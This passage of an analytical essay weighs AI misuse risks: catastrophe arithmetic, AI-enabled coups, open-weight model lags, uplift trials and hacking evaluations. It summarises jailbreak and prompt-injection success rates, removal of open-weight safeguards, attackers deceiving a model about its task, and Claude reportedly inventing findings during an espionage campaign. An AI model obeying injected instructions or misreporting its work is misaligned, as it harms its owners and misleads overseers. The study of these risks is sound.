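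Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each person then has a probability 1 − *p* of not causing one. If their chances are independent, the probability that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of actors | Chance for each, per year | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | In ten years |
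|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Ten fairly dangerous people pose almost the same risk as a thousand who each have little chance of success, because for small probabilities the total risk depends mainly on *n* multiplied by *p*. A government could therefore reduce the risk either by leaving fewer people able to try or by making each attempt less likely to work. If the police stop 900 of the thousand, as in the last row, the annual risk is one per cent, which sounds tolerable but comes to nearly one in ten over a decade.

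These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *p*. In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker says that people who give a highly improbable event a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 are essentially reporting how confident they feel. In the debate with Russell, he also worried that such calculations could justify spending any amount on any imaginable risk, including toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether it should. That is a fair response to the gerbil example, but it doesn't provide an estimate of *p*.

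Independence is also a strong assumption. The villains might all depend on the same stolen model or newly published technique, which would make them all more dangerous at once. If this raised the annual chance for each of ten actors from 1 to 5 per cent, the total would rise from 9.6 to 40 per cent. One good defence could likewise lower all their chances together. The formula also ignores how villains affect one another. A failed attempt might teach the next person what to do differently or frighten governments into a crackdown, and two people who each want to rule the world will presumably obstruct each other.

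Uncertainty about whether a lone villain could cause a catastrophe at all matters even more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is feasible, in which case each of ten actors has a 10 per cent chance of causing one every year, and a 90 per cent chance that it is impossible however many people try. The average for each actor is still 1 per cent a year, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 6.5 per cent in the first year and only 10 per cent over ten years, compared with 63 per cent in the table. Multiplying small probabilities over many villains and many years, without allowing for the possibility that they all face the same obstacle, can therefore exaggerate the danger several times over.

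### The vulnerable world and the unilateralist's curse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently by then. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we cannot put a ball back.

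One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Real bombs happen to need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before doing the research. In the imaginary world, cities could start being destroyed even if the number of people who want to blow one up stayed the same.

"Nothing reliably stops him" is Russell's version of a condition that Bostrom describes at greater length. In Bostrom's account, states can't prevent every small group from doing something nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Russell's Dr Evil wants a world to rule, so he wouldn't destroy civilisation deliberately, but he could do it by accident. The danger therefore extends beyond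 Bostrom's would-be destroyers to people with more ordinary ambitions.

If Bostrom is right, the obvious remedy is much more surveillance and policing, which has its own dangers. One is that a government that expects to find a Dr Evil everywhere will sometimes attack people who pose no such threat. In his newspaper essay, Pinker recalls that fear of Saddam Hussein's supposed nuclear weapons programme helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

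The unilateralist's curse is a different problem, which affects people who mean well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten laboratories each consider publishing the parameters of a powerful model. Publication would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite. The most optimistic laboratory effectively makes the decision. If the laboratories' errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

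The arithmetic is the same as for the villains, but this is not misuse, because none of the laboratories intends harm. The two cases also need different remedies. A well-meaning laboratory that learns about the unilateralist's curse has a reason to check its judgement against the other nine before it acts. That would not deter Dr Evil, who already knows that everyone else disagrees with him.

### Would a villain risk his own life?

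One might object that a rational villain would not build a machine that could kill him. Fear for one's own life does seem to restrain powerful people. Pinker notes that the world has survived Stalin and Mao, half-mad despots with nuclear weapons. A reader commenting on *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argued that self-preservation keeps the nuclear powers from launching their weapons, and that many people would have to take part in such a decision.

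This objection works best against someone who believes that the machine is likely to kill him. If he thinks the danger is small, the gamble can be rational. Suppose a villain rates being dead at 0, his present life at 50 and ruling the world at 100. He thinks his machine has a 60 per cent chance of making him ruler, a 5 per cent chance of killing him and a 35 per cent chance of changing nothing. The gamble is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.35 × 50 = 77.5 to him, well above the 50 he has now. This calculation takes full account of his own death but ignores the deaths of everyone else.

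He may also be wrong that the risk is 5 per cent. If a hundred villains estimate the risk and only the boldest go ahead, they will tend to be the ones who underestimated it most, just as the laboratory that publishes tends to be the one that overestimated the benefits. A few people, such as suicide bombers, don't mind dying.

Still, the objection rules out some candidates. A cautious villain might wait until he could get a loyal machine, especially if he had no rivals and no police pursuing him. The objection is also stronger against a villain who leads an organisation than against one who works alone, because a leader who doesn't mind dying usually needs help from people who do.

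### Can one person do the work of an organisation?

Taking over or destroying the world takes a lot of work. The reader who commented on Schneier's post thought that a rogue actor might do local damage, but that one person was less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid was. Pinker mocks the fear that teenagers will "brew a genocidal virus or take down the internet from their bedrooms". History supports their view, since the deadliest projects so far have needed armies, factories and many officials.

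Russell answers that general-purpose AI would supply the organisation. In the *Daedalus* essay, he writes that everyone could in principle command "an entire organization composed of software agents and physical robots", which could design and build factories, cook dinner for a hundred guests, or do whatever else needed doing. He sets politics and economics aside and presents this as a benefit, but if everyone could command such an organisation, Dr Evil could too.

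In the debate with Pinker, Russell gave a military example. He estimated that private owners hold at least a hundred million Kalashnikov rifles. These rifles haven't killed a large part of humanity because each needs a person to carry it. Putting a million armed soldiers in the field, he said, takes another ten million people to feed, train, transport and protect them. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their targets without human supervision, need no such support, and he claimed that a single truckload could kill a million people.

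Russell also roughly estimated the cost of killing with bullets. In the Second World War, armies fired between 1,000 and 10,000 bullets for every person who died. Using a middle figure of about 3,000, he estimated that each death cost roughly $1,000 in today's money. He said autonomous weapons would be much cheaper, even if only a quarter of them found and killed someone. At that success rate, killing one person takes four weapons, so each would have to cost less than $250 to be cheaper than bullets. However, his estimate leaves out the cost of guns and aircraft, and including it would strengthen his argument.

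Pinker responded that people should compare smart weapons with dumb ones, which have done enormous harm, and that smarter weapons might do less. This may be true of a war between armies, but it doesn't address Russell's point that such weapons would let a much smaller group kill as many people as an army could.

Pinker has a better reply elsewhere in the debate. He argues that an AI system can't learn everything about the physical world by thinking, and that it has to do experiments, which can't be rushed. That is a serious obstacle for someone in a bunker, who needs materials, equipment and time. Buying the materials and equipment may also attract attention. Software attacks avoid much of this difficulty, unlike biological and mechanical ones.

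Russell's answer also has a gap, because building an AI system that can replace an organisation may itself require an organisation. Training a leading model takes staff, computers and a lot of money. This objection applies most to a malicious builder, who has to train his own model. It applies less to a malicious modifier, who can download or steal a model that somebody else has paid for, and least to a malicious user, who only has to get round a company's safeguards.

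### Better AI for the defenders

One reply is that even if Dr Evil gets a powerful system, the police, the army and software companies will have powerful systems too, and probably more of them. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, an explainer for general readers, attributes this reply to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning and Meta's former chief AI scientist. He and others have suggested that "good guys" could counter misuse with more powerful defensive AI.

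According to the explainer, the plan holds some promise, but the defensive AI must be reliably good, which nobody yet knows how to achieve, and it must keep a strong advantage over any AI that isn't. Russell assumes in his argument that a safe design exists. Within that argument, LeCun's side therefore already has a reliably good AI, and the plan depends on whether that AI can keep its advantage.

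A defender with ten times as many computers could still lose, because some attacks are easier than the defence against them. For example, it might be much easier to infect people than to cure them. Making a system safe may also reduce its speed or ability, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. If the defender's machine stops to ask permission and Dr Evil's doesn't, the defender may need a considerable lead just to keep up.

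Even imperfect defence can reduce the risk substantially. In the earlier calculation, a thousand actors with a 0.01 per cent chance each produced a risk of 9.5 per cent a year. If defensive AI blocked 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the risk would fall to about 0.1 per cent. LeCun's reply is therefore persuasive, provided that defenders get their tools before attackers do and use them. It is least convincing for attacks that are over before defenders can notice and respond.

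Somebody also has to control the defensive AI. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reported that LeCun himself doesn't want AI "controlled by a small number of companies on the West Coast" of the United States, and that he favours open systems. Open systems would make good tools available to many more defenders, but also to Dr Evil.

### A villain who is already in charge

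Dr Evil may be less of a worry than heads of government, company executives and people inside AI laboratories, who have a better chance of seizing power because they already have money, staff and access to the best systems. In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could let a very small group or even one person take over a country. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems that somebody has secretly made loyal to himself, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

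Their argument works because coups have always needed helpers. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to guard the buildings and officials to run the ministries, and if enough of them refuse, he fails. Russell's remark about Kalashnikovs applies here too, because each rifle needs a person to carry it, and that person can refuse. Loyal machines can't be relied on to refuse, and a president with enough of them could do without the soldiers.

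Others who work on AI share the worry. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, separates the danger of people using AI to seize power from the danger of individuals using it to cause destruction, and he includes AI companies among those who might seize power. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether anyone could control a superintelligence. But he said that whoever did would be enormously powerful, and that this was a separate concern from the risk of extinction. Russell raises a similar possibility in the *Daedalus* essay, that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard general-purpose AI.

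This objection changes who the villain is but doesn't refute the argument. It even makes some of the premises easier to defend. An insider doesn't need to steal or train a powerful system because he works where one is kept, and the police may not stop a head of government who commands them. The danger that such a villain will lose control of his machine becomes less central, since he can employ good engineers. He wants a loyal machine that works, so a design that is merely controllable would help him. Only a machine that also gave weight to everyone else's preferences would obstruct him, and he might be able to order its makers to change it.

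It also complicates the remedy the calculation seemed to recommend, which was to keep powerful AI away from the thousand unlikely villains. Restricting access leaves fewer people who could abuse the technology, but it makes each of them more powerful. If only two governments had it, and each had a 5 per cent chance a year of abusing it catastrophically, the yearly risk would be 9.8 per cent, slightly more than the thousand villains posed together. Restricting access makes people safer only if somebody can keep a check on those who still have it.

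## What malicious actors can obtain, and what AI has added so far

A head of government can order a company to hand over its best AI system, but an outsider has to use one that its developer still controls, alter one that he has downloaded or stolen, or train his own. Using a system the developer controls is cheap, but the developer can stop him. Altering or training a model avoids this, but usually means using an older model or paying much more.

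### Using a guarded system

A malicious user can get access to some of the best AI on sale by opening an account, but the model runs on the developer's computers. Anderljung and Hazell explain that this lets the developer filter requests and answers, check customers against lists of known scammers or potential terrorists, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The developer can also fix a safeguard after someone gets past it.

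Some of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from companies that sell guarded systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported Anthropic's tests of simple techniques for getting round safeguards. The techniques worked 64 to 100 per cent of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Anthropic's guarded Claude models. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which means anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, or weights. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, and the failure of simple techniques is little evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

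Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety, published a wider comparison of models in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the comparison found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Safeguards therefore make a system harder to misuse, but a determined user may still get some harmful help from it.

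An attacker may not need an account. He can hide instructions in a document or web page for somebody else's AI agent to read, a technique called prompt injection. Gray Swan gave its attackers 15 attempts at each scenario, and they compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. In a real attack, the agent's owner would be a victim, so checking the owner's identity would not help.

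### Altering a model that somebody else has trained

Once a malicious modifier has a copy of the model on his own computers, nobody can monitor his requests, close his account or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people with access to the parameters can often undo it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When AISI measured the hacking abilities of recent open-weight models in 2026, their safeguards barely hindered the tests.

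Running them is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

A malicious actor who uses an open-weight model gives up some ability, because the best closed models have usually been ahead. Researchers express the difference as a lag, the time since the best closed model was only as good as today's best open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the average lag at four months for January to late May 2026. It had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

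Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day of the period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these samples, which is a generous test. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

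Epoch AI also gives two reasons why even this may be an underestimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

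Lags on hacking are similar or a little longer. AISI compared models on 70 short cyber tasks, suited to people ranging from technically minded novices to experts with ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models had caught up somewhat. It treated the result from longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and it warned against applying either figure to abilities other than hacking. It also thought its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

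In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made a large jump in hacking ability. AISI did not predict whether open-weight models would match it. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, could also build complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first, and they presented GLM-5.3 as the end of that head start. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's analyst Alexander Barry, placed GLM-5.3 further back. It was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but it scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had separately estimated that open-weight models lagged by 5.7 months on cyber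 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

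| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber tasks, open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

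A short lag can mean a large gap in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a widely used index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The article suggested that the lag of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, might grow to nine months. Their developers were losing access to rented chips, and American companies were making it harder to train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a practice called distillation. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation.

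A modifier in late 2026 could therefore get roughly what a paying customer had three to seven months earlier, without the customer's restrictions. A thief might face no lag at all, since he could steal a model as soon as its developer had trained it, even before it went on sale.

### Training a model from scratch

A malicious builder has to pay for his own compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Epoch AI estimates the number of arithmetic operations used to train some well-known models. The table converts these estimates into rough chip rental prices, assuming that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. At that rate, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

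| Model | Released | Operations in training | Epoch AI's ability score | Rough cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | $29 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 | $5 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | $690 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | $92 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | $8 million |

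Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and it gives none for newer leading models such as GPT-5.5. The last column also leaves out staff, data, failed attempts and the experiments developers run to decide what to train. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3 at about $5.6 million, close to the figure in the table, and said this excluded its earlier research. A criminal with $8 million couldn't train a model like Kimi K2.5 with the money alone, because he would also need people who knew how to do it.

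Still, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen a long way. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 less than three years later, with little more than a quarter of the compute. It also roughly matched Grok 4, a model only six months older that may have used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. If the developers of models that used less compute learned from the outputs of models that used more, the comparison slightly overstates their efficiency, but a malicious builder could try to do the same.

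*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how falling costs affect rich and poor developers. In its framework, spending *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₐ depends on how efficient the training methods are. Hardware gets cheaper and methods improve, so the same money buys a better model every year.

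This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance over time, which also helps the rich.

Pilz and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, while AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. If both trends held for some other kind of model, its price would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 million next year and $2.2 million after three years. A small developer might then be able to afford it, but a company that still spent $100 million could afford the equivalent of 45 such models, or a single much better one.

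The richest developers have widened their lead by increasing their spending faster than others and keeping some of their discoveries secret. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest spenders' models and spread to others later. Governments can watch a few large companies fairly easily, and the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

This is only partly reassuring, because a villain needs only a model that is good enough for his plan, even if better ones exist. Once he can afford such a model, a company's lead stops protecting people unless the company or a government has used the time to build a defence. Pilz and colleagues think this could work for software, where defenders can use a stronger model to find weaknesses before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where defence may be harder than attack.

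### Uplift depends on the comparison

A model is only useful to a villain if it lets him do something he couldn't do otherwise. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other tools available to him. To measure it, a researcher needs a baseline, which is what similar people achieve without the AI.

Suppose 5 per cent of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 10 per cent succeed with the internet and a chatbot. The chatbot has doubled their chance of success, and if a thousand people try, about 50 more will succeed. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent would also double the chance, but it would add only 0.1 successes per thousand attempts on average. A large uplift on a nearly impossible task may therefore matter less than a small uplift on an easier one, although this also depends on how much damage a success would do. In the earlier calculation about many villains,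 uplift raises each villain's chance of success, while cheap downloadable models raise the number who can try.

The right baseline for measuring what AI adds depends on the question. A government that wants to know whether chatbots have made biological attacks easier should compare them with search engines and textbooks. A company deciding whether to release a new open-weight model should also consider what people can already do with the previous one. If the new model is only slightly better, releasing it adds little to what attackers can do, even if both models are much more useful to them than search engines and textbooks.

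Tests of AI models without human users don't measure uplift, though they can suggest where to look for it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. One group of researchers tested whether such models help novices in a laboratory.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

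Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had the same four-hour lesson in using LLMs beforehand. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

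The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They got safety training and a list of goals but no instructions on how to reach them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no uplift on its main measure, but with only nine successes in total, it couldn't estimate the effect precisely. The result is compatible with LLMs making success two and a half times as likely, or cutting its likelihood by three quarters.

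Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of participants to succeed without LLMs and 40.4 per cent to succeed with them, but far fewer did. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so its result is not proof that chatbots don't help.

Other results suggest a modest benefit from LLMs. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with LLMs and 55.3 per cent without, and those with LLMs succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and at 21 of them more people reached the stage with LLMs than without, though few finished.

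Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks and estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. It still suggests that any help LLMs gave the average participant was limited.

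One reason may be that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as judging whether cells look healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM. The LLMs also made mistakes that a novice couldn't spot, often giving wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials. People who used them ordered supplies sooner but, because of these mistakes, were no more likely to order the right ones. Those who used LLMs most did no better at cell culture than those who used them little. By the end, people with LLMs found them less useful than they had in the second week, while people without them had become more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

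The trial was easier than a real attempt at misuse in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a toxin's design is dangerous only in the hands of someone who can make and distribute the toxin. The participants also practised separate steps rather than one continuous project, and parts of the work were simpler than in a real attempt. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, all of which the trial forbade.

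The LLMs were also the best of mid-2025, with some newer ones added in August. The companies' safety filters were turned off, so the trial probably gave participants more help than ordinary customers could get at the time. Later models may be considerably more useful, and people may have got better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

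### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Hacking requires no manual skill from the AI's user, and the results there are more worrying. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps from first foothold to full success, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The model carries out the attack by itself, and testers record how far it gets.

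In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulation of this kind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second. This suggested that the jump in ability wasn't limited to one company.

By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the two most reliable in six and seven out of ten attempts. These figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI. Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot AI, finished once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. A modifier who already had GLM-5.2 could therefore get about six steps further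 on average with Kimi K3.

Completing the course once in ten attempts is poor by the standards of the best models, but it could be enough for an attacker. If he attacks 20 similar networks, with an independent 10 per cent chance of success each time, he has an 88 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. The true chance per attempt could be well above or below 10 per cent, since ten attempts are too few to measure it accurately.

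Kimi K3 did worse on a separate test of turning known flaws in Google Chrome into working attacks. It achieved full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American closed models' outer safeguards, so these figures measure what the models can do rather than what a malicious customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

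The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real targets. Nobody is defending it, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that a way through exists. The model also starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. Many real networks fit that description, though a well-run bank's does not.

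More money can make a model considerably more dangerous. The Decoder reports that in a Lyptus Research study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human expert about three hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, the small pieces of text that LLMs read and write. With ten million tokens, it had the same chance on a task that takes an expert ten and a half hours. Tests with tight budgets may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

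These tests have no group of people working without AI, so they don't measure uplift directly. But a complete novice can do almost nothing without AI, so if a model can carry out an attack alone, his uplift could be almost everything the model can do, while an expert who could have done the job himself saves 20 hours of work.

### Real software and a real campaign

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on real software. When programmers fix a security flaw, they sometimes publish the fix before users receive it, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. GLM-5.3 did this by itself for six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 worth of compute. A malicious website could then have read files and stolen passwords from a visitor who only loaded the page.

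This is stronger evidence than a simulated network because Firefox has about 200 million users and wasn't built as a test target. But this evidence doesn't give a figure for uplift either. The gap between publishing a fix and delivering it was already a known weakness that skilled people could exploit. GLM-5.3 reduces the skill and money required, and far more people can afford $1,000 than the services of a professional hacker.

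Researchers depend heavily on AI companies for evidence of how criminals and spies have used their products. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers misled the model about the purpose of its work. People chose the targets and approved the important decisions, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in between.

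Outside experts criticised the report, noting that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that security companies normally share so that others can recognise an attack. Without them, nobody outside the company could check its account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everybody else could. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. False claims like these waste attackers' time, so the share of the work that AI did isn't the same as the share of labour it saved.

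Even if every detail of Anthropic's account is correct, there is no baseline for what the group could have done without Claude. A state-sponsored group presumably has its own hackers, who might have broken into the same organisations anyway. AI may have let the group attack more of them at once, but the account can't show how many more.

The case shows a difference between using a model with safeguards and altering one's own copy. The safeguards failed to stop the group at first, but Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have been watching. The published record of misuse will therefore tend to leave out people who alter their own copies.

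### Why a builder is a different case

People who use or modify AI models can already get useful help with attacks on software, while the evidence of help with biology is weaker and older. We can't infer much from either finding about a man who wants to build superhuman AI in a bunker, because he needs to create a system more capable than any in these tests, rather than get a model's help with an attack. No experiment has measured how close an outsider could come to that.

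If Pilz and colleagues are right, the largest spenders will probably build superhuman AI first, and it will be some time before anyone else can afford to. In the meantime, someone may well release or steal an equally capable model. Dr Evil could then modify that model instead of training his own.

A gifted developer with little money might overtake richer competitors by discovering a much more efficient training method and keeping it secret. Pilz and colleagues exclude this possibility in the simplest form of their model, which assumes that everyone has the same access to better training methods. Kimi K2.5 roughly matches Grok 4, which suggests that spending matters less than it might appear, but its developer, Moonshot AI, is a well-funded company.

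The uplift results don't transfer easily either. In the biology trial, progress depended on inexperienced people's manual skill and on whether they noticed the LLM's mistakes. An organisation of software agents and robots, like the one Russell describes, wouldn't have those weaknesses, so a modest uplift for students in 2025 is no evidence that it would fail.

The hacking results don't show that Dr Evil would succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path. Harm has to begin, spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it and leave people unable to recover, and each step needs its own evidence. In the hacking test The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside the network and has to compromise about 20 undefended machines. Dr Evil would have to compromise systems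 whose owners fight back, then use that access to gain lasting power over people.

If a careful company built superhuman AI first and the open-weight lag stayed at around six months, defenders would have about that long to use the new system before a modifier had something similar. But the six-month figure comes from much weaker models and might not hold after such a large advance. The company could pull further ahead if the new system improved its research, or it could decline to release anything comparable. If someone stole the model in its first week, defenders would have almost no time.

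## The overuse argument, step by step

Suppose nobody steals the superhuman system, the company that built it keeps it safe and sells it to everyone, and it does what people ask. Russell thinks this could still end badly because people might stop learning how to run their own civilisation. In a 2023 CNN interview, he said that losing the incentive to learn would be "another form of catastrophe", even if the machines were safe.

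### Four things people mean by overuse

People who worry about overuse may mean any of four things. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when one should have checked or rejected it. Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. People can also lose the power to make decisions, because they hand it over or because nobody acts on what they decide. And they can become so dependent on machines that they couldn't stop using them even if they wanted to.

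The hospital whose staff forgot how to read X-rays is an example of deskilling. If its software also chooses which patients need surgery, and the doctors have to accept its choices, the doctors have lost power. If the hospital later wants radiologists again, but nobody is left who can train them, its dependence on the software has become irreversible.

These problems can occur separately. A radiologist who is careless for one afternoon keeps her skills. A surgeon whose insurer makes her follow the software's advice has lost power but can still operate. A head of department who has forgotten how to read X-rays may still have the authority to overrule the software, although she can no longer judge well when to do so. People can often recover a lost skill, as pilots do by taking refresher courses.

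Enfeeblement combines deskilling, loss of power and irreversible dependence across a whole society. Overreliance may lead to it but is a much smaller problem. An experiment that finds people accept a chatbot's wrong answers falls far short of showing that a civilisation will become unable to run itself.
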